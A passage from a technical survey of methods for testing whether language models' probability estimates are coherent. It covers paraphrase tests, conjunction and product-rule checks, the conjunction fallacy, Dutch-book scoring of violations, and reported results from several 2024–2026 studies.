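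However, this definition can assign two credences to one claim, because each wording of the claim produces its own question and its own ratio. For example, "Will Denmark beat Norway?" might give 0.6 while "Will Norway lose to Denmark?" gives 0.5. The definition only works for models whose answers don't change when the question is reworded, so a model has to pass a paraphrase test before the definition is applied to it.

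Other researchers take positions in between. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats probabilities from calibrated probes as estimates of how strongly a model's internal state supports a claim, not as readings of one definite credence. These estimates were rarely exactly coherent, but modest adjustments were usually enough to make them coherent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which checks a model's stated beliefs against its decisions, points out that a decision-maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent, so incoherence does not prove that a report is insincere. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) treats coherence as a property of the model's responses and makes no claim about beliefs.

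Incoherent numbers can't be used as probabilities, whether the fault lies in the method of asking or in the model's credences. The dispute over which is at fault matters more for deciding what to do about them. Asking a different question may be enough if the method is at fault, but it won't fix the model's credences.

### Testing three methods against the laws of probability

Matta and colleagues tested three measures of confidence: stated numbers, the relative probability of "True", and agreement among sampled answers. Their main model was Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model. For each question, they sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 0.5. They also used Qwen to judge which answers had the same meaning.

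The normalization test used 1,500 short factual questions from SimpleQA. Each question has only one correct answer, so the probabilities of all the different answers should add up to 1. The conjunction and entailment tests used questions from MuSiQue that take two steps to answer, such as "Which river runs through the city where this novelist was born?" The model's credence in the final answer should equal its credence in the right city multiplied by its credence in the river given that city. It should also be no higher than the credence in the river given the city, since knowing the city makes the river easier to name. A further test compared the model's confidence across rewordings of the same fact.

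The table gives the results that the paper reports for each method separately. It also includes two measures of how well the numbers match the truth.

| | Stated number | Relative probability of "True" | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the sum over answers from 1 | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Gap between the two-step question and the product of its parts | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
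| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| Chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |

Distances of 4 and 5 from 1 mean the sums were far too high, because probabilities can't add up to less than 0. Six different answers to one question, each with a probability near 1, would give a distance of about 5. Agreement among samples scores 0 only because the fractions of samples giving each answer always add up to 1.

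A sum below 1 can be coherent, since the right answer may be one that the model never gave. Llama-3.2-3B, one of nine further models in the study, apparently got no SimpleQA question right. Its stated numbers had a calibration error of 0 and a distance of exactly 1, as would happen if it gave each of its answers a probability of 0. The test counts this as a large deviation, but those probabilities would be both coherent and accurate.

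On the entailment test, agreement among samples gave the harder question a higher probability than the easier one in 31.0% of cases, compared with 4.9% for the methods whose answers cluster near 1. Matta and colleagues conclude that sampling reveals incoherence in the model that the other methods hide.

A coherent model can fail this test, so that conclusion is too strong. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to the novelist having been born in Cologne and 0.2 to Göttingen, and is certain that Cologne is on the Rhine. Asked which river the novelist's birthplace is on, it answers "the Rhine" with probability 0.8. If the correct city is Göttingen, the easier question includes that fact and asks only for the river, and the model may give just 0.6 to "the Leine". The test records a violation because 0.8 is more than 0.6, but the two numbers are about different rivers and are consistent. The conjunction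 test would compare 0.8 with 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and report an even larger error. A fair version would keep only the questions where the city the model chose itself matches the one given in the easier question.

Chance also affects the violation rates, because sixteen samples give only a rough estimate of each credence. If the two credences were equal, the harder question would often get the higher estimate by luck. The nine further models had violation rates from 14.3% to 40.0% where the researchers ran this test, but the standard errors imply only about 14 to 40 usable questions per model.

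In the same study, telling Llama-3-8B to think step by step reduced its conjunction gap from 0.244 to 0.144 and its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212, but its sensitivity to rewording barely changed (0.498 to 0.488). A version of Llama-3.1-70B with additional training on human preferences had a slightly lower calibration error than the original (0.325 instead of 0.365), but its conjunction gap was 15% larger, and its scores no longer separated right answers from wrong ones any better than chance.

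### Why answers near 1 pass

In the table, stated numbers have by far the smallest conjunction gap and the worst calibration error. The gap is small because almost all of the stated numbers are close to 1, so their products are also close to 1. If a model gave 0.98 to every question, its answer for a conjunction would differ from the product, 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96, by only 0.02, even if its answers did not reflect how the questions are related.

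In general, a model that gives the same probability *c* to every question misses by

$$c - c^2 = c(1-c).$$

This is 0.09 for *c* = 0.9, 0.21 for 0.7 and 0.25 for 0.5, which is the maximum. The average gap of 0.257 for agreement among samples is therefore slightly worse than the gap of a model that answers 0.5 to everything. (Some of it may come from questions where the model had the wrong city in mind.)

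The entailment and rewording tests have the same weakness, because probabilities that are all close to 1 can't be far apart. Normalization avoids this problem because it adds the probabilities of rival answers, and several probabilities near 1 add up to well above 1. A useful test of conjunctions or paraphrases needs claims the model is uncertain about.

### How to run a paraphrase test

Tests of rewording are older than most current language models. ParaRel, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021, contains facts in several interchangeable wordings, so that researchers can check whether a model completes each of them with the same answer. A test of probabilities is stricter, since a model can give the same answer to two wordings with a credence of 0.9 in one case and 0.5 in the other. It can proceed as follows:

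1. Choose claims to which the model gives middling probabilities.
2. Write several rewordings of each claim, or have a language model generate them. Vary the vocabulary, the sentence structure and the order of the information.
3. Check that each rewording entails the original and that the original entails the rewording.
4. Ask for the probability of each wording several times, in a new session each time and with the same settings.
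5. Compare the variation between wordings with the variation among repeats of a single wording.

Two wordings make the same claim only if each entails the other, so the check has to run in both directions. "The bridge will close in March" entails "the bridge will close by the end of April", but the second claim can be true without the first and should get a higher probability. A person or another model can do the checking. Matta and colleagues cite audits in which automated judges grouped short factual answers correctly about 94% of the time.

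Near-paraphrases can stay in the test if the comparison allows for the difference between them. Coherent probabilities for two claims can differ by at most the probability that exactly one of the claims is true. Suppose the claims are that Ms Berg will win the election and that she will become mayor. If there is a 0.03 chance that only one of these will happen, the two probabilities can differ by up to 0.03, so a gap of 0.10 is inconsistent.

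The repeats matter because a model's answers often vary even when the wording stays the same. Suppose there are *R* repeats of each wording. If $\bar{p}_j$ is the average answer for wording *j* and $s^2$ is the typical variance among repeats of one wording, the variance due to wording is approximately

$$\sigma^2_{\text{wording}} = \operatorname{Var}_j(\bar{p}_j) - \frac{s^2}{R}.$$

For example, three wordings might average 0.60, 0.66 and 0.72, which is a variance of 0.0036. If each wording is asked four times and its answers have a standard deviation of 0.06, the formula gives 0.0036 − 0.0009 = 0.0027, or a standard deviation of about 0.05 due to wording. If each wording were asked only once, the formula would give 0, and the whole difference could be noise. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* similarly compares variation across framings of a task with variation across repeats of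 a standard prompt. Potash distinguishes noise caused by rewording from incoherence that remains under every wording.

### How much rewording changes the answer

A paraphrase result is hard to interpret without such a baseline. In the main experiment by Matta and colleagues, confidence based on agreement among samples differed by 0.163 on average between two wordings of a fact. But each wording had its own 16 samples. If a model's true rate of agreement is 0.7 for both wordings, two sets of 16 samples will differ by about 0.13 on average by chance. Matta and colleagues attribute the 0.163 difference to the independent sampling. Confidence differed by only 0.025 with the methods whose scores cluster near 1, for the reason already given.

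For the nine further models, the spread across wordings ranged from 0.252 to 0.677 with sampling and from 0.123 to 0.642 with stated numbers. These spreads are large, but they are not comparable with the 0.163, because a range tends to grow as more wordings are added. The paper describes its ParaRel sample in two ways, as 1,500 facts with two wordings each and as 214 conversations about 35 facts. It also states in one place that smaller models are more sensitive to rewording, but its figures for the Llama family rise from 0.252 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.625 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

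Two other studies from 2026 find rewording mostly harmless. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten methods on eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They reworded the instruction but not the question, for instance changing "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". They also measured how much scores differed between sampled answers with the same meaning and between answers with different meanings. The table shows results for four of the methods, with one figure for each of two question sets, SciQ and PopQA. The first two columns of results are standard deviations. The last shows how much more scores differ between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

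| Method | Across instructions | Across equivalent answers | Extra difference between different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.00, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Relative probability of "True" | 0.05, 0.07 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.18, 0.25 |
| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.08, 0.05 | 0.21, 0.10 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.02, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |

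The variation across instructions is small, but this was a mild test. The questions kept their original wording, and the calculation leaves out any instruction that changed the model's answer.

The last column is more worrying. Stated probabilities hardly change when the answer changes, although two rival answers can't both be probable. This fits the finding that the probabilities of different answers can sum to 6. A probe at the end of the question can't tell answers apart, because it reads the activations before the model has written one. For the same reason, it is perfectly stable, so stability under rewording is useful only if a method also responds to changes in meaning.

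Dixon tested whether probability estimates stay stable when a prompt is reworded and still change when the evidence does. He gave two small OpenAI models evidence about simulated situations and estimated the probability of each possible state from the phrases the models chose. In 24 scenarios with two repeats each, paraphrasing the prompt kept the estimate within a margin he had set in advance in 93.8% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. Putting the evidence before the definitions of the states, without changing the content, lowered these figures to 70.8% and 81.3%. Adding an irrelevant sentence moved the estimates only slightly on average. Replacing a piece of evidence with a contradictory one moved them in the right direction in 95.8% and 100% of cases, so the estimates were not stable merely because they failed to respond to evidence.

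The sample is small and the two models date from 2024 and 2025, but the contrast suggests that a paraphrase test that only swaps words could miss a larger effect from the order of the information. For forecasts based on a long file of evidence, varying the order may matter more than varying the wording.

### Joining a claim to its own paraphrase

These studies compare the probabilities a model gives to different wordings. A more direct test would be to ask the model for the probability of both together: "How likely is it that Denmark will beat Norway and that Norway will lose to Denmark?" If the model gives each wording 0.6, it should also give the pair 0.6. It would give 0.36 if it treated the wordings as independent.

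If the model gives the wrong probability for the pair, the mistake could be in its arithmetic or in its reading of the sentences. People rarely state a claim twice in one sentence, so a model may interpret the two halves as different claims. Asking "How likely is it that exactly one of these two statements is true?" can separate these explanations. The answer should be 0. If the model answers 0 but still gives the pair 0.36, it has treated the statements as equivalent and multiplied their probabilities anyway. If it answers 0.2, it has treated them as different claims, and the coherent probability for the pair would be (0.6 + 0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.5.

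The test also needs a pair of independent claims for comparison, such as a Danish win and heads in a coin toss in Lima. A model that always gives a pair the probability of its less likely member would pass the paraphrase test, but it would give this pair 0.5 instead of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. As in the other conjunction tests, a wrong multiplication is easiest to see when the claims have probabilities near 0.5.

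### Separate sessions and shared prompts

In a paraphrase test, each wording needs its own session. If both wordings are in one prompt, the model can write 0.6 for "Denmark will beat Norway", identify "Norway will lose to Denmark" as the same claim, and copy the number. The answers would also agree if both were 0.9. Consistent answers in a shared prompt show that the model can identify how the claims are related and make its numbers fit, but not that it would have given the second claim the same probability if that claim had appeared alone.

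Andrews and Sarkar chose separate sessions as their standard method to imitate services where different users ask different questions, but they also tried prompts that asked about several events at once. These shared prompts test whether the model can reconcile claims presented together. A model that does this well may still give answers that don't fit together when each claim is presented in a separate session.

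Matta and colleagues argue that a model's answers should be consistent across separate sessions because the questions are about the same world. A person who is asked about rain in one conversation and about rain and cold in another still has to obey the conjunction rule. This is right about the model's credences. But they are answering the objection that separate sessions are like separate people, who need not agree, and that objection has some force if the model's reasoning varies randomly. Different sessions may then produce different arguments before the model answers. Averaging several sessions for each question removes most of this variation, and any remaining inconsistency needs another explanation.

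Whether to ask about related claims separately or together should depend on how the probabilities will be used. A forecasting service that answers thousands of customers separately needs numbers that agree across sessions. An analyst who wants a single table of related probabilities can put all the claims in one prompt, preferably several times in different orders, because the first number the model writes may influence the rest.

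## Testing conjunctions and conditional probabilities against their parts

A paraphrase test compares answers that should be equal. A tester can also check a model's answer for a compound claim against its answers for the parts. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to "a storm will hit the harbour tomorrow" and 0.40 to "the ferry will stay in port tomorrow". Four tests could find a fault in its further answers. They are in rough order of strength:

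1. A conjunction is no more probable than either of its parts. The model fails if it gives 0.35 to "a storm will hit and the ferry will stay in port", because this can't happen without a storm, which has only 0.30.
2. The probabilities of two claims add up to the probability that both are true plus the probability that at least one is. If the model gives 0.20 to both and 0.60 to at least one, it fails, because 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 but 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80.
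3. By the product rule, the probability of one claim times the conditional probability of the other equals the probability of both. If the model gives 0.90 to the ferry staying in port given a storm, the product is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, so an answer of 0.20 for both fails.
4. By the law of total probability, the probability of a claim is the average of its conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each condition. If the model gives 0.05 to the ferry staying in port given no storm, the average is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.305, but its direct answer was 0.40.

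The later tests catch errors that the earlier ones miss. The answer of 0.20 for both claims being true passes the first test but fails the next two. If the model changed its answers to 0.27 for both being true and 0.43 for at least one being true, it would pass the first three tests but still fail the fourth.

However, the order is only rough. A model that gives 0.35 to both the conjunction and "at least one" passes the second test but fails the first. A model that answers 0.5 to every question passes every test except the product rule, which it misses by 0.25. The product rule is therefore the hardest of the four to satisfy without considering how the claims are related.

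### The conjunction fallacy

People often fail even the first test by judging a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this error in 1983 and called it the *conjunction fallacy*. In their best-known problem, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. When asked whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, many people choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The usual explanation is that they judge by resemblance, and Linda matches their idea of a feminist better than their idea of a bank teller.

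No single probability distribution can produce these answers. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) shows that a formal model of the two decisions can reproduce the fallacy only if making one decision interferes with the other.

A language model may also commit the conjunction fallacy because someone asked it to imitate a person. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models that imitated human participants rated "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller", as the participants did. Most of the models exaggerated the error. On average, the participants rated "feminist bank teller" 3.38 and "bank teller" 2.43, while DeepSeek V4-Flash rated them 4.72 and 2.46. These ratings reflect the models' predictions of what people would say, so they are poor evidence about the models' own probabilities.

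### Errors that cancel

In an early study of models' own estimates, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs, such as rain and cold, were about the weather in England on a random day in 2025. The rest were mostly about politics, the economy and technology. For each pair, they prompted the models separately for the probability of each event, of both, of at least one, and of each without the other.

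The researchers combined the answers into eight sums that should all equal 0. One of them is the second test above, with the right side subtracted from the left:

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0.$$

Another is

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ without } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0.$$

Both sums add two probabilities, but the first subtracts two and the second subtracts only one. In people's judgments, sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms average close to 0, sums with one extra added term average above 0, and sums with two extra average about twice as high. All four models showed the same pattern. None was coherent, although larger models and lower temperatures reduced the errors.

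Such a pattern would arise if every answer were pulled towards 0.5. Zhu and Griffiths suggest a mechanism from a theory of human judgment, the Bayesian Sampler. On this theory, a person has a coherent underlying probability *θ* but can't read it directly. The person imagines *N* cases, counts those in which the event happens, and combines the count with a prior expectation centred on 0.5. If *β* is the strength of that expectation, the average answer is

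$$\frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta}.$$

Take *N* = 10, *β* = 1 and three underlying probabilities from the harbour example: 0.30 for a storm, 0.13 for the ferry staying in port without a storm, and 0.43 for at least one of the two events. The average answers are 0.333, 0.192 and 0.442. The underlying probabilities satisfy the second equation, since 0.30 + 0.13 − 0.43 = 0, but the average answers give 0.083. Each answer contains an extra *β*/(*N* + 2*β*), or 1/12, and one of the three extras is left uncancelled. In the first equation, two extras cancel the other two, so a model can pass that test on average even if every answer is biased.

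If the formula uses the same *N* for every question, a larger *θ* always gives a larger average answer, so only chance could put a conjunction above its part. But a harder question might get fewer samples, which could raise the conjunction's average above its part's. For example, a claim with an underlying probability of 0.10 and ten samples gets an average answer of 0.17, while a conjunction containing it, with an underlying probability of 0.08 and five samples, gets 0.20.

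There is little evidence for this mechanism in language models. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question, the answers varied most near 0.5 and least near 0 and 1, as expected if the model is sampling. But answers near 0 or 1 have less room to vary under almost any explanation. In a rival theory, people misread some of their samples, which also pulls the average towards 0.5. Zhu and Griffiths concede that their results don't distinguish between the two theories. They prefer the Bayesian one because next-word prediction can be rewritten as Bayesian inference about a hidden quantity. That argument relies on an assumption they admit may not hold for tokens, and they did not test it directly.

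### Newer models and the textbook problem

*From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) reports that models still often chose the conjunction, and that ChatGPT-4 frequently changed its answer when it was given the same prompt again. Several newer models rarely violate the conjunction rule. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked models for probabilities in short everyday scenarios. The table gives their English results for five models. The third column shows how often a probability moved the wrong way as evidence in one direction grew stronger. The last column gives the sum of the average probabilities of success and failure in the same scenario, which should be 100%.

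| Model | Conjunction violations | Wrong-way responses to evidence | Success plus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% | 94.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% | 92.3% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% | 105.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% | 106.1% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% | 112.2% |

The conjunction test's failure rates come in steps of five points, which suggests only about twenty comparisons, so Haiku's 5% may be a single failure. Across ten languages, the failure rate averaged 0.5% for Sonnet and 8.5% for Haiku. Passing this test, the weakest one, didn't make a model coherent. Sonnet never ranked a conjunction above its part in English, but its probabilities for success and failure added up to almost eight points less than 100%. Some of the wrong-way responses may be noise between two similar pieces of evidence.

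A model may also pass the first test because the Linda problem and its solution appear many times in its training data. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made small edits to 97 famous puzzles so that the answers became obvious. In their version of the Linda problem, the description states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. The second option is therefore certain, and neither option is a conjunction. OpenAI's o1 nevertheless explained the conjunction fallacy and answered "bank teller".

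Over the whole set, o1 solved 86.7% of the original puzzles and 59.8% of the edited ones. These scores overstate how often a small edit misleads a model, because the puzzle writers were told to try again if large models weren't fooled. Malek and colleagues also put 64 of the edited puzzles into new settings. Every model did better on these than on the versions that resembled the famous originals, which suggests that familiar wording caused some of the errors. Selection also affects this comparison, because the researchers used o1 and a Gemini model to write the new settings and kept a version only if the model that wrote it could also solve it.

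In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, the TypeSafe model that returns probabilities instead of text. They gave it a Linda-type problem in its original form and in an edited form that still contained a conjunction. Jev answered the original correctly in all 500 attempts and the edited version wrongly in all 500. Its average confidence in the wrong answer was about 95%.

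Repeating one prompt 500 times gives little evidence about other prompts, so the researchers wrote 30 more scenarios. Jev chose the conjunction in 54% of responses. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine, and in two others, swapping the two options changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%. Imperatrice and colleagues note that the contrast between the original and edited wording doesn't prove Jev memorised the original, because the edited wording may be harder.

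Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, also found that disguising the standard wording of probability problems reduced the accuracy of eight models by over 20%. A conjunction test should therefore use new scenarios, in both orders. It should also ask for each probability separately, because a model that knows the conjunction rule can pick the more probable option even if its separate estimates break the rule.

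### Turning a violation into a betting loss

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built an automatic system for testing forecasts of real events. It starts with yes-or-no questions, including 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 based on news articles. GPT-4o then writes related questions, such as the negation of a question or the conjunction of two. To avoid combining unrelated questions, such as the value of SpaceX given Sri Lanka's rice harvest, a model rates how relevant the questions are to each other, and the system keeps the highest-rated combinations. Another model call rejects sets that lack the intended logical relation. The forecaster answers each remaining question separately.

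The system runs ten checks, including all four tests above. To put the violations on one scale, it treats each forecast as a price set by an automated bookmaker, and a trader bets by moving the price. If the trader moves a claim's price from *f* to *p*, the trader's gain is

$$\log\frac{p}{f} \;\text{ if the claim is true,} \qquad \log\frac{1-p}{1-f} \;\text{ if it is false.}$$

A loss counts as a negative gain. The size of a violation is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee whatever happens.

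Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 both to "Denmark will beat Norway" and to "Denmark will not beat Norway", and a trader moves both prices to 0.5. The trader loses log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 on the claim that turns out true and gains log(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on the false one, for a profit of about 0.04 whatever the result.

An error of a given size produces a larger profit when a probability is near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a claim and its negation add up to 1.1, and the profit is 0.01. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is also off by 0.1, but the profit is 0.057. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the profit is at least 0.01, a threshold that allows for small random differences between answers.

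They then tested whether inconsistent models are also worse forecasters, measuring error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The first two columns of the table give the correlation between a forecaster's violations and its Brier score on each question set. The last column shows how often o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on the two sets.

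| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions | Failures by o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule for two claims | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41%, 66% |
| Product rule for three claims | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30%, 54% |
| Conjunction within the Fréchet bounds | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24%, 23% |
| Claim and negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58%, 52% |
| Paraphrases get equal probabilities | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56%, 53% |
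| "A or B" equals A plus "B without A" | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60%, 63% |
| A plus B equals "both" plus "at least one" | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65%, 57% |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47%, 45% |

The product rule predicted accuracy best overall, possibly because a forecaster can't pass it by giving similar answers to everything. On the news questions, the three checks with the highest correlations are the only three of the ten that a forecaster would fail by always answering 0.5. The pattern is weaker on the forecasting-site questions, where one of those three has a correlation of only 0.20.

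The correlation of 0.92 comes from a small group of forecasters and is the highest of many that the researchers calculated. The researchers left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. They also point out that better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent. A general knowledge test predicted Brier scores too, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, though not as well as the product rule did. The results support using the product rule to compare forecasters before anyone knows the outcomes. They don't show that making a forecaster more consistent makes it more accurate, and the researchers' own attempt to do this, ArbitrageForecaster, did not reliably improve accuracy.

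### Inferring a hidden fact

The law of total probability predicted accuracy poorly in that study, but it can be a demanding test when the model has to infer the condition from evidence. Potash built such a test, partly with Scientist AI in mind, a proposed system whose training would penalise this kind of inconsistency. His items belong to four families:

| Family | What the model reads | The hidden fact |
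|---|---|---|
| Sources | Reports on a claim, with each source's record of past reports | Whether one source is careful or careless |
| Diagnosis | An inspection log for a faulty machine | Which of three faults it has |
| Causal | Counts of outcomes under two treatments, such as slow and fast charging of batteries | Which production line a battery came from |
| Linked claims | Reports on two to five sub-claims that make up a larger claim | Whether a linking sub-claim is true, or whether a source is careful |

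The linked claims come from HoVer, a collection of claims that take several facts to verify. Potash used invented names so that models couldn't answer from memory. Items in every family except the causal one have a full version, which states every probability, and a qualitative version, which uses words such as "usually".

In one full item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that it won't. From the stated probabilities, the Gazette is careful with probability 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The weighted average is

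$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307,$$

which is also the correct direct answer. The model has to give each of these probabilities in a separate session. Its own weighted average is the *decomposed answer*, D.

Potash measures the gap between the direct and decomposed answers in log-odds:

$$r = \log\frac{P(X)}{1-P(X)} - \log\frac{D}{1-D}.$$

If a model's direct estimate is 0.40 and the estimate computed from its parts is 0.307, the *residual*, which is the difference between their log-odds, is about 0.41. Log-odds give more weight to changes in small probabilities, so raising 1% to 2% shifts them by about 0.7, roughly the same as raising 33% to 50%.

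A residual can come from random variation in the answers, so Potash asked some questions in three wordings. Suppose the residuals for one item are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and those for another are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The first model judgment is inconsistent under every wording. The second varies a lot but is consistent on average. To separate the two effects over *n* items, he first averages the variance among the three wordings, which gives the noise variance $\sigma^2$. He then squares each item's average residual $\bar r_i$, takes the mean of the squares and subtracts the noise that remains in an average of three:

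$$\text{persistent residual}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}.$$

For the two items, the noise variance is (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13 and the mean square is (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125. The persistent residual is √(0.125 − 0.043), or about 0.29. A noisy but coherent model would score about 0.

The table shows the results for seven models. An asterisk marks a persistent residual whose 95% interval excludes 0.

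| Model | Average size of residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual | Reasoning tokens per answer | Decomposed answer closer to truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08* | 400 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27* | 16,900 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28* | 4,400 | 49% |
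| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35* | 1,100 | 44% |

Gemini and GLM have the same average residual, but most of GLM's inconsistency changes with the wording, so averaging several answers should reduce it. Much of Gemini's inconsistency remains under every wording. DeepSeek was nearly exact on most items and far off on a few, which raises its persistent residual because squaring gives large errors more weight. The intervals are wide (0 to 0.14 for Opus, for example) because the noise estimates use only 57 items.

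The persistent errors mostly differed from item to item, so subtracting a fixed amount from every answer wouldn't remove them. The models also didn't share a tendency to overrate conjunctions. On the qualitative linked claims, DeepSeek's direct answers for the conjunction averaged 0.19 higher than its decomposed answers, while Gemini's averaged 0.32 lower.

### Where the models failed

The average residuals for four of the models show where the difficulty lies:

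| Items | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, full | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Sources, full | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Linked claims, full | 0.012 | 0.186 | 0.169 | 0.376 |
| Diagnosis, qualitative | 0.044 | 0.094 | 0.075 | 0.110 |
| Sources, qualitative | 0.152 | 0.078 | 0.261 | 0.382 |
| Linked claims, qualitative | 0.164 | 0.307 | 0.641 | 0.798 |

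The largest residuals are on the qualitative linked claims, where the model has to turn words into numbers and combine several sub-claims. DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku had trouble combining sub-claims even when they were given every number. GPT-6.1 Sol had trouble mainly with the verbal descriptions, and did about as well on linked claims as on sources. The linked claims need longer calculations than the other items, so the conjunction itself may not be the only cause.

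Direct answers were also less accurate when the residual was large. Depending on the model, their average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was below 0.1. The comparison is weak for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which had only two and four residuals above 0.5, respectively. On qualitative items, some of the measured error also comes from how a model interprets a word like "usually", because the correct answer depends on a number the model isn't given.

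Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens. They differ from the others in many ways, so Potash also compared different wordings of the same question within each model. The wording that led to more reasoning produced answers that were no more or less coherent. These results don't show whether reasoning itself helps, because Potash never turned it off. In the study by Matta and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning reduced the conjunction gap of Llama-3-8B.

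Breaking a question into parts gave an answer closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases. It reduced the average error for three models, by at most 0.07. A decomposed answer depends on several estimates, and an error in any of them can carry over into the result. Decomposition is therefore better as a check on the direct answer than as an automatic replacement for it.

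### Reading a failure

A failed test can have several causes, and repeating the question in different wordings helps distinguish them. In the earlier example, the model gives a probability of 0.30 to a storm, 0.40 to the ferry staying in port, and 0.90 to the ferry staying in port given a storm. By the product rule, it should give 0.27 to both events happening together. The table shows four patterns its answers might follow.

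| Answers for "both" in three wordings | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.35, 0.26 | Noise |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | A misread question |
| 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | Assumed independence |
| 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 | Inconsistent judgment |

Noise scatters the answers around the right value. Their average here is 0.27, so the tester should average more answers before attributing the error to the model's judgment. Noise matters most in the first test when a conjunction is almost as probable as one of its parts, because a small random change can reverse their order.

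A model that misreads a question often gives an answer that would be correct for another question. In the second row of the table, the model gave the probability of the ferry staying in port *given* a storm. Potash found a real case among the causal items. The question was how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever production line it came from. The correct answer was 0.605. DeepSeek made no mistakes in its calculation, but its answer of 0.6735 was exactly the success rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Most of those came from the older line, whose batteries did better under slow charging.

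In the Linda problem, someone might also take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not active in the feminist movement. A tester can rule out this misreading by writing "Linda is a bank teller, whether or not she is active in the feminist movement".

If the model treats the events as independent, its answer for both equals the product of their separate probabilities, here 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. But it gave a 0.90 probability that the ferry stays in port if there is a storm, which implies that the events are dependent. Assuming independence might also explain some of Gemini's low answers on the linked claims, because reports from a shared source make the sub-claims depend on each other. Potash didn't test this.

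The last row suggests an inconsistent judgment, because the answers barely change with the wording and match no other obvious quantity. The test can't show which probability is wrong. The correct probability of both events happening together might be 0.27, or the ferry might be less likely to stay in port during a storm than the model said. Potash was able to check this against known answers. When the residual was above 0.5, the decomposed answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku, so always using the decomposed answer would have helped Gemini and hurt Haiku.

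## Measuring incoherence across a whole set of claims

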